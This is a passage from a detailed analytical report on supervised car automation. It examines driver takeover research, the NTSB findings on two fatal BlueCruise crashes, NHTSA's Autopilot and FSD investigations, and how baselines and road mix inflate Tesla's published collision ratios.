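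Even so, a manufacturer should not treat owners' confidence in surveys as evidence that they will react quickly. Accepting responsibility is not enough evidence either, because participants rated their responsibility high in both modes, with no significant difference between them, although their reaction times did differ significantly. Some participants also said they felt less responsible on straight or quiet stretches of road, where supervised cars cover many of their miles.

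### Look, notice, decide, act

To catch a silent failure, drivers must be watching the road, notice that something is wrong, decide that the car will not deal with it, and brake or steer in time. Researchers have measured parts of this sequence in different situations, so the times below cannot simply be added up.

A driver who is already watching the road needs no time to look up, but one who isn't may spend all the available time doing so. In Tempe, the safety driver looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. In an IIHS study reported by Malay Mail (2024), drivers using Tesla's older Autopilot took about three seconds on average to respond to its reminders to pay attention. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, which doesn't require looking up. They were also responding to a prompt, which a silent failure doesn't provide.

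Noticing is harder to time, because a hazard often develops gradually. *From Awareness to Intent* measured how 48 drivers responded to six silent failures each in a simulator. Some hazards were in plain view, such as roadworks ahead. Others were hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, where the vehicle was the only clue. The hazard or clue appeared about ten seconds before the collision, and drivers intervened on average only 1.1 seconds before it. They therefore spent roughly nine seconds looking, noticing and deciding, although much of that was reasonable waiting, since a parked vehicle is not yet an emergency. Drivers intervened about 1.1 seconds earlier for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

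The experiment also recorded brain and muscle activity, which might in principle have separated the time drivers take to decide from the time they take to act. The peak of a brain signal linked to movement and the first tensing of the muscles were 0.27 seconds apart on average, but the standard deviation was 4.5 seconds. With that much scatter, a safety case can't use the average as the time it takes to decide.

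Drivers' decisions to take over on real roads are easier to study by looking at what the car was doing just beforehand. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. About two thirds involved carmakers' own systems and the rest involved openpilot, software that owners can add to a car. Wang and Zhou looked at "looming", the speed at which the car closes on the one ahead divided by the gap between them, and calculated what it would have been if a person had been driving for the previous second. For every 0.01 per second by which actual looming exceeded this estimate, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. For example, a car closing at 5 metres per second on another 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.1 per second. If a person would have slowed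 enough to be closing at 4.5 metres per second, the excess is 0.01 per second. Drivers seem to decide partly by comparing the car's driving with how they would drive themselves, although this excess improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

Drivers then need time for their braking to take effect. In two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, typically less than a tenth of a second before. But where drivers braked, the average time to collision did not reach its minimum until about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. The median time until the conflict ended was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of these conflicts lasted more than five seconds.

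A takeover 1.1 seconds before impact therefore leaves little margin. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.87 seconds without braking. A driver who brakes that hard with one second left stops just short of a stationary obstacle. With half a second left, the car hits it at about 33 km/h, even if the brakes reach full force immediately.

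### How many failures drivers missed

*From Awareness to Intent* reports 186 takeovers and 32 events in which the driver did nothing, a miss rate of about 15%. The drivers were aged 23 to 42, were familiar with driver assistance systems and had just practised on a silent failure. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events, but the published counts cover only 218. The miss rate across all 288 could be anywhere from 11% to 35%, depending on what happened in the other 70.

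Some of the 186 takeovers may not have prevented a collision. The simulator registered a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, and then skipped the rest of the scene. A driver who braked just before impact counted as successful, so the share of failures that would have ended in a crash was probably higher than the miss rate.

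In the regression, the estimated odds of a takeover were about fifteen times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. The exact factors are uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but they support estimating separate miss rates for day and night.

The experiment also tested displays projected onto the view of the road. Marking the objects the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation. Drawing the car's planned path raised their trust but did not significantly improve their awareness. Drivers with better awareness caught more failures, so a display that mainly builds trust is a poor choice for a car that drivers must still supervise.

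Takeover speed alone is also a poor measure of takeover quality. Sekadakis and Yannis, who reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that quicker takeovers went with harder braking and steering and more weaving in the lane. Haste may not be the cause, since emergencies require drivers to react both quickly and forcefully. But a manufacturer that reports only reaction times does not show whether its drivers kept the car under control.

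### Why the results may not transfer

George and colleagues told participants that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions, and instructed them, "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely". The automation then failed every 1.4 km. If a customer's car fails dangerously once in 1,000 miles, its failures are over 1,000 times rarer and, by Koopman's argument, harder to catch. The participants also had no phone or touchscreen to distract them and less than 15 minutes in which to become bored.

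Only the first failure each participant meets can be much of a surprise, and the Delft experiment has 24 of these. Even if all 24 drivers had caught theirs, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar drivers who would miss a first failure would be about 12%. Counting all 192 failures would lower the bound to 1.6%, but that treats each driver's eight runs as independent, even though drivers grow more suspicious over the runs. Showing that drivers miss no more than one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 failures without a miss.

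The kind of failure also matters. In the Delft experiment, drivers could feel the wheel turn in their hands when the car made a mistake. If a car runs a red light because it fails to brake, the driver feels nothing through the wheel. Shared steering would help little there, and a steering experiment can't show how quickly drivers would brake. Earlier experiments found much higher miss rates with other failures. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites one in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane.

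Some differences work the other way. People may take more risks in a simulator because they can't be hurt, and the Delft simulator did not move, so drivers could not feel the car swerve. Many participants also had little experience of automated cars. The result is therefore probably too favourable as an estimate for long-term owners, but this is not certain.

### Attention over weeks of use

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is the most comprehensive recent comparison of supervised and manual driving. It combined 19 studies on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. With Level 2 automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, but their mental workload was not significantly different from when they drove manually. Supervising seems to take about as much effort as driving, which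 may be one reason people stop supervising. The comparison does not show how this changes as drivers get used to a car.

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for a month in two trials. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covers 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the second two weeks than in the first two. Drivers in the third group were often distracted from the start, and were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers could not tell whether this explained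 the difference.

In the other trial, reported in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for just over 12,000 miles. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. IIHS concluded that drivers quickly learned to work around the system's limits. A driver who learns to nudge the wheel at the right moment will set off fewer serious warnings without watching the road more closely, so a manufacturer can't treat a drop in warnings as proof of better attention.

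Older studies suggest that drivers' attention can start high and then fall. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* (2023) found that new users initially paid more attention with Level 2 automation on than when driving themselves. After six to eight weeks, their attention had dropped significantly on the simpler highway. A test on the first day alone would have suggested that automation makes drivers more attentive. IIHS had warned in 2020, in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, that some drivers may be "lulled into a false sense of security over time".

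These trials all involved simpler systems than FSD (Supervised). Drivers supervising an end-to-end model in a city might pay more attention, because more happens, or less, because the car handles so much of it. The trials also lasted only weeks, which is too short for most drivers to experience a rare, dangerous failure, so the trials recorded inattention but not its consequences.

### Which figures belong in a safety case

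George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use results from experiments like theirs as evidence in safety cases when applying for official approval. They call their results preliminary, and a manufacturer should not assume that a reaction time from 24 young people in Delft applies to a million customers. Comparisons between designs are more robust because, when the same drivers try two kinds of steering, their age and alertness affect both results. A manufacturer could reasonably use such an experiment to choose between two interfaces, and then check the choice on the road.

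Simulator experiments can also refute a claim more easily than they can support it. If alert drivers who have practised for a failure still miss about 15% of the hidden pedestrians, roadworks and similar hazards in an experiment, a manufacturer can hardly claim that its customers will catch 999 in 1,000 of the same failures without explaining what its customers have that the participants lacked, such as a better warning system. Even if the participants had caught every failure, the manufacturer would still have to show that its customers pay as much attention after six months.

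The overall miss rate can be estimated by combining laboratory data on how often attentive and distracted drivers miss failures with field data on how often drivers are distracted. Suppose attentive drivers miss 1% of failures and distracted drivers miss 40% (both rates are invented). If drivers are distracted 10% of the time, they miss 4.9% of failures overall. If they are distracted 30% of the time, about the level of the most distracted Volvo group, they miss 12.7%. More than twice as many failures would go uncorrected in the same car, purely because of how its drivers behave.

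As in the day and night example, the result is too low if failures cluster where drivers are least attentive, and too high if people put their phones away in heavy traffic and the car fails mostly there. To check, a manufacturer has to record where its customers look, what they do with their hands and when the driving model makes mistakes, all on the same trips, and repeat this after updates. A theoretical model of the driver can't replace these recordings. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compared such a model with a year of recordings from over 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The driver model predicted glances into the car that were slightly too long with lane centring on and slightly too short with it off, so it exaggerated the effect of automation.

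The failures that drivers miss are the hardest to count, because takeover records contain only the ones they caught. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, that vehicle was clearly visible on video, but the car's recorded signals showed it late, wrongly or not at all. These look like silent failures, although the recordings do not show what caused the mismatch. To estimate how many such failures drivers miss, someone would have to search the rest of the driving for the same mismatch and count the cases in which the driver did nothing. Most of those cases would have ended harmlessly, so neither crash reports nor takeover records would contain them.

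## US investigations of crashes in supervised cars

When a driver misses a failure and someone dies, two federal agencies may reconstruct what the driver, the automation and the driver monitoring each did. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, determines probable causes and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order a recall. It normally starts an investigation with a preliminary evaluation and upgrades this to an engineering analysis if it remains concerned.

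The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (31 March 2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Mustang Mach-Es running Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and three people died. The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation.

### What BlueCruise left to the driver

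BlueCruise is a simpler, earlier kind of system than FSD (Supervised). It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the car ahead, with steering that centres the car in its lane. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on motorways that Ford has mapped, at up to 80 mph.

Above 65 mph, the cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still respond, but only if the combined camera and radar data gave it high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

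At night on a fast motorway, the driver was therefore the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car. The owner's manual warned of various limitations but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Koopman accepts a limitation if drivers can easily understand it, but Ford's customers had no good way to find out about this cut-off, which its engineers knew exactly.

Ford relied on a camera on the steering column to keep drivers watching the road. The system counted a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away. It then gave a warning, followed by more urgent ones, and finally braked. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the timer.

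### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 pm, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication. The road was lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

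The Ford driver was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. The monitoring system warned him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he alternated between looking at the screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died.

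Throughout those last five seconds, the monitoring system classified the Ford driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. His glances were long enough to restart the timer but too short for him to recognise that the Honda was stationary. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. In an earlier study, half of the clips contained a hazard, and people detected most of the hazards in less than half a second. These results support Koopman's argument that people are worse at catching rare failures, although the viewers were not driving.

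Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter rule. It expects a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. This rule would recognise the San Antonio driver's pattern of glances, but it might not have prevented the crash. If he looked at the road for two seconds after either warning, the count would have restarted, and it might have reached 10 only in the last few seconds before the crash or not at all.

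The car's sensor detections are unknown because the module that should have stored them saved nothing from the crash. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but never requested. The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention", which is another reason not to treat drivers' confidence as evidence that they were alert.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

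Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Mach-E swerved around them and crashed into the barriers. The Mach-E then hit the Elantra. The Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car, both died.

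This time the module saved its data. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was tracking a moving vehicle in the next lane, probably the one that had swerved. It then registered no vehicle ahead for about a second. It detected a stationary vehicle 15 metres away only 0.4 seconds before impact, and gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act on it.

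The Mach-E's monitoring system had warned the driver 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it registered her as looking at the road and rated her attentive with high confidence. However, an image from its camera two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another driver sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone. The system classified him as looking at the windscreen every time, because the camera faced the driver and could not capture what was between the wheel and the road.

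The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08, and a blood test found the active ingredient of cannabis. Her speed of 71 mph gave her at most about five seconds to see the Elantra, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph. Ford let drivers set the speed-limit version of its cruise control up to 20 mph over the limit, and let them use BlueCruise without it. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph.

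### Overreliance and its alternatives

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was driver distraction due to overreliance on the automation, and that the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed. In the Philadelphia crash, it found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction due to overreliance on the automation. It listed speeding and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

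Overreliance is an inference in both cases, since drivers also look at navigation screens when they steer for themselves, and someone with that much alcohol in her blood might have crashed in any car. The San Antonio crash is better evidence of overreliance because the driver was sober as far as the police could tell, had driven the car for over 11,000 miles, and went back to the screen after two warnings. There is much less doubt about the driver monitoring, which rated both drivers attentive in the seconds when they most needed a warning. Any supervised car's safety case has to claim that the monitoring detects a driver who has stopped watching, and the two crashes contradict that claim.

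These crashes could happen without anything in the car failing, because the cruise control was designed not to respond to stationary cars at that speed and the timer was designed to restart after a glance. ISO 21448 addresses hazards of this kind. In a statement ArcaMax published, Ford's spokesperson said that the NTSB had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor, but the impaired driver in San Antonio was in the stopped Honda.

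The NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring recognise repeated short glances and tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it. It also asked that BlueCruise work only with emergency braking switched on, and that it allow less speeding. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better monitoring in all new Level 2 cars and to make manufacturers record what the automation was doing before a crash. It had first asked for such records in 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NHTSA has been running its own inquiry into BlueCruise.

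Better automatic braking would help even if drivers' behavior doesn't change. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to at least start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed reduces the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

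### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla's older system for steering within a lane and controlling speed, covered far more crashes in less detail. It began in August 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road, and became an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that had occurred by August 2023. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle having hit the Tesla, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

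NHTSA found that in 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function, apparently without realising. At least 13 fatal crashes involved foreseeable misuse. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of these at least ten seconds before.

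NHTSA concluded that Tesla's controls on driver engagement were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. The 211 frontal crashes contradict the claim that supervisors stay alert. The 111 accidental disengagements indicate a problem with the interface instead, since drivers who don't know that automated steering is off cannot be expected to steer. Evidence that the automation keeps its lane well would not address either problem.

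In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to issue a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering function away from motorways, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising.

NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that had received the remedy. By the following month it had counted 20 such crashes. Part of the remedy took effect only if owners opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. A safety case that relied on that part would need evidence of how many drivers had it switched on. NHTSA had not announced a result by late 2025.

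### FSD when the cameras cannot see

FSD (Supervised) depends on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can blind them. Tesla's software is meant to detect when its view is degraded and alert the driver. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, of whether the software does so in time. The preliminary evaluation that led to it, PE24031, began in October 2024 with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the number of cars covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

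Carscoops reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only just before impact. In other crashes under similar conditions, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. These silent failures are unusual because the driver can usually see the fog or glare, but not whether the cameras can cope with it. Someone whose car has driven through light fog without trouble has little reason to expect it to fail in slightly thicker fog.

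In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA says that some drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. People learn to ignore an alert that sounds too often, so a company may have good reason to soften one. But a driver looking elsewhere will not notice a silent yellow message, so the change needs evidence from drivers as well as from the detection software.

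NHTSA also lists fifteen public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision. But when a user asked on X whether he could text while using it, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It is unknown whether any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read such posts. But drivers decide how closely to watch partly based on what the manufacturer tells them, so a safety case that assumes constant supervision has to cover the company's advertising too.

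Tesla has updated the detection software since the inquiry began. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have helped in only three of the nine crashes. Carscoops instead takes three to be the number of crashes to which FSD's handling of poor visibility may have contributed. The update would leave most of the problem unsolved if CBT News is right, whereas Carscoops' reading implies that most of the nine crashes may have had other causes.

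NHTSA is investigating whether the car detects when visibility is too poor for the system and warns the driver early enough to act. It still calls the failure an "alleged defect" and has not decided whether to seek a recall. It asked Tesla how often the software had detected poor visibility correctly, missed it or raised a false alarm, and requested any research on how fast drivers take over. A manufacturer with a complete safety case would have most of this on file. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. It did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgrade in March, Transport Topics reports.

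### FSD at red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation, PE25012, after 58 reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and the inquiry covered about 2.9 million cars. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light, and four of those six caused injuries. Other reports described cars crossing into oncoming lanes or going straight from a turning lane. By December, NHTSA had identified at least 80 violations, from 62 driver complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 media reports.

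The six crashes are counterexamples to the claim that either the model or the driver will stop a supervised car at a red light, but they do not show why the drivers failed to intervene. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. A car that stops correctly at a red light and then sets off again, which Koopman would call a misbehaviour, leaves its driver very little time to react. If the car instead approached the light without slowing, the driver had longer to notice, and the failure to do so needs explaining.

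Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. Errors that recur in one place are useful to engineers, who can reproduce them. But a fix at one junction is weak evidence that the car will handle others with a similar layout.

Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA's questions because staff had to review thousands of records by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline to late February 2026. The following month, Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD in NHTSA visibility crash probe* reported three concurrent federal inquiries into FSD. By then, NHTSA had not announced that FSD's behaviour at red lights was a defect.

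### Mechanisms without rates

Investigators have incomplete figures for both crashes and distance driven, the two numbers needed to calculate a crash rate. US manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, but they can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmit automatically. Ranking companies by these counts would penalise the company that is better at finding out about its crashes.

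Even Tesla's count may be incomplete. NHTSA suspects that Tesla has under-reported crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek, and Tesla has said that limits in how it labels its data prevented it from identifying them consistently, as Carscoops reports. NHTSA has now asked for the distance driven each month since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Those figures would not be enough to assess the crash rate in EA26002, which requires the miles driven in fog, dust and glare, and a baseline of people driving themselves in the same conditions. Even with those data, the rate would be imprecise, because nine crashes give a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17 for the expected number.

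Crash files also contain mostly drivers who failed, because attentive drivers who brake in time for a stopped car do not appear in them. The NTSB found inattention stemming from overreliance in each of its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, but this does not mean that most drivers are inattentive. In the invented example used earlier, drivers are distracted 10% of the time and miss 40% of failures when distracted, but only 1% when attentive. Distracted drivers would then account for 82% of missed failures, and a similar share of the crashes an investigator sees, even though drivers are attentive 90% of the time.

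A single crash can still refute a claim that something never happens, and investigators can sometimes use it to learn about every car of the same design. The phone test after the Philadelphia crash showed a camera blind spot common to all Mach-Es, though it did not measure how many drivers hold a phone above the wheel.

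## Tesla's published collision rates: baseline and severity

Crash investigators don't know the distance driven, so they can't calculate a collision rate. Tesla knows this distance for its own cars because they automatically transmit their mileage and collisions. It publishes collision rates for FSD (Supervised) every quarter. Tesla Mag, a French news site, read the latest figures from Tesla's page on 27 October 2026. Over twelve months, Teslas in North America drove 9.48 billion miles with FSD and had 1,579 major collisions, or one for every 6.01 million miles.

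| Driving in North America | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla from before 2014, without those features | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, work while a person drives. Tesla defines a collision according to a federal regulation. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla counts collisions regardless of who caused them.

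With FSD, a Tesla goes about nine times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, but only three times as far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. For minor collisions, the ratios are about 7.8 and 2.6.

With 1,579 collisions, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% either way, or 5.7 to 6.3 million miles per major collision, so chance has little effect on these results. But the choice of baseline changes the result by a factor of three.

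The rate has also changed over time. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives an earlier count of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. The software may have improved since then, but the total distance driven has also more than doubled, so the drivers and the roads they chose may have changed too.

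### How Tesla estimates the US average

Most US cars do not send collision data to anyone, so Tesla estimates the US average from government data. It divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Tesla chose these crashes because it judged them closest to its own major collisions. It also considered two other federal databases, one covering all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which only damage property, and one covering only fatal crashes.

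They are still a poor match, because a crash can leave a car undriveable without setting off an airbag. The US average therefore includes many crashes that would not count as major if they happened to a Tesla, which makes FSD look better. In May 2026, Reuters published an examination of Tesla's statistics, which Carrier Management republished. In it, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, recalculated Tesla's earlier claim that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with FSD or Autopilot on. When he used only the crashes in the federal data in which airbags deployed, the advantage fell to about threefold. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed.

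Benedetti made this correction for an earlier version of the claim, so applying it to the October figures gives only a rough estimate. The average US vehicle would travel about 2 million miles between airbag crashes. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features travels about as far between major collisions, and a Tesla from before 2014 travels less than half as far. It would be surprising if ordinary traffic did this well, given how many old cars it includes. Tesla also counts collisions in which only a restraint other than an airbag deployed, which makes its own cars look worse and may be part of the explanation. The US average is therefore too uncertain to show how much better FSD is than ordinary traffic.

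Underreporting biases the comparison against Tesla by making the US average look safer than it is. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas Tesla's cars report theirs automatically. The bias is probably smaller for crashes that need a tow truck, because drivers are more likely to call the police after those.

Tesla has no direct national count of minor collisions, so it assumes that other vehicles have the same ratio as its manually driven cars, about three minor collisions for every major one. It also uses data from its own fleet to split the US average between highways and other roads. Tesla's claims of seven times fewer minor collisions and six times fewer collisions off the highway therefore depend on the same tow-away figure as the ninefold claim. If that figure overstates the US rate of major collisions by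 a factor of three, all three claims are inflated.

### Newer cars and different drivers

Vehicle age also favours FSD in the comparison with the US average. Teslas average 4.1 years old and US vehicles 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures that Reuters cites. Most new cars of any make have safety equipment that the average car lacks. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that a buyer who wants automated driving should compare FSD with a rival such as General Motors' Super Cruise.

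The comparison with manually driven Teslas removes most of this bias, but probably not all of it. Tesla's *Article 39* is a more detailed set of statistics that the company gave European regulators, named after the legal provision under which it sought approval. Its FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer. The manually driven cars covered 25 billion miles in ten months, a rate that matches the 30 billion miles a year Tesla gives for its whole US fleet. So the file seems to compare newer cars using FSD with Teslas of all ages.

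The drivers may differ as well. Koopman noticed that Teslas from before 2014 went 776,000 miles between major collisions on non-highway roads, compared with 505,000 for the US average, although the cars are of similar age. He suggests that Tesla owners may be better drivers or live in safer places, or that Tesla may be missing some crashes. The mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing could also explain the gap.

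Drivers who use FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners. Koopman suspects that those who pay for it are more mature and live in wealthier areas with better roads. This would make FSD look better, but nobody outside Tesla has the data to check. Tesla could compare the same owners' driving with and without FSD. That would remove differences between drivers, but the trips on which they chose to use FSD could still differ from their other trips.

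### How road mix changes the ratio

Cars have fewer collisions per mile on highways than in towns, and that difference alone can make FSD look safer. In a hypothetical example, every car has one major collision per 5 million miles on highways and one per million miles in towns, whether or not FSD is on. The FSD and non-FSD groups each drive 100 million miles.

| | Highway miles | Highway collisions | Town miles | Town collisions | Total collisions |
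|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With FSD | 80 million | 16 | 20 million | 20 | 36 |
| Manual | 40 million | 8 | 60 million | 60 | 68 |

FSD seems to make driving 1.9 times safer (68 collisions divided by 36), although it has prevented none. An analyst can correct this by applying the manual collision rate for each type of road to FSD's mix of roads. Manual drivers would then have had 16 collisions on highways and 20 in towns, the same as with FSD, so the advantage disappears. If FSD had prevented a quarter of the collisions on both types of road, it would have had 27, and the ratio would be 2.5 without the correction (68 divided by 27) and 1.3 with it (36 divided by 27).

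Differences in road type seriously distorted the comparisons in Tesla's older reports on Autopilot, a system meant for highways. In October 2025, Tesla claimed that drivers using Autopilot were nine times less likely to crash than unassisted drivers, down from ten times earlier that year (Nedelea, 2025, *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*). The transport researcher Noah Goodall had adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for road type and driver demographics, and found that lower crash rates on freeways explained much of the apparent benefit. Tesla removed Autopilot from the comparison in November 2025 and now reports results for highways and other roads separately.

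### Tesla's reductions by road type

The European file is detailed enough to correct for road mix. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025 and divides roads into four classes: highways, arterials (main through roads), urban collectors (busier streets within a town) and local access roads such as residential streets. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features.

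| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

With all roads combined, the manual rate is about 2.5 times the FSD rate. The 1.9 billion miles driven with FSD would have produced about 753 major collisions at the manual rate for each class of road, but they produced 382. Adjusting for road class thus lowers the ratio to about 2.0, so road mix accounts for a substantial part of the difference, but not all of it.

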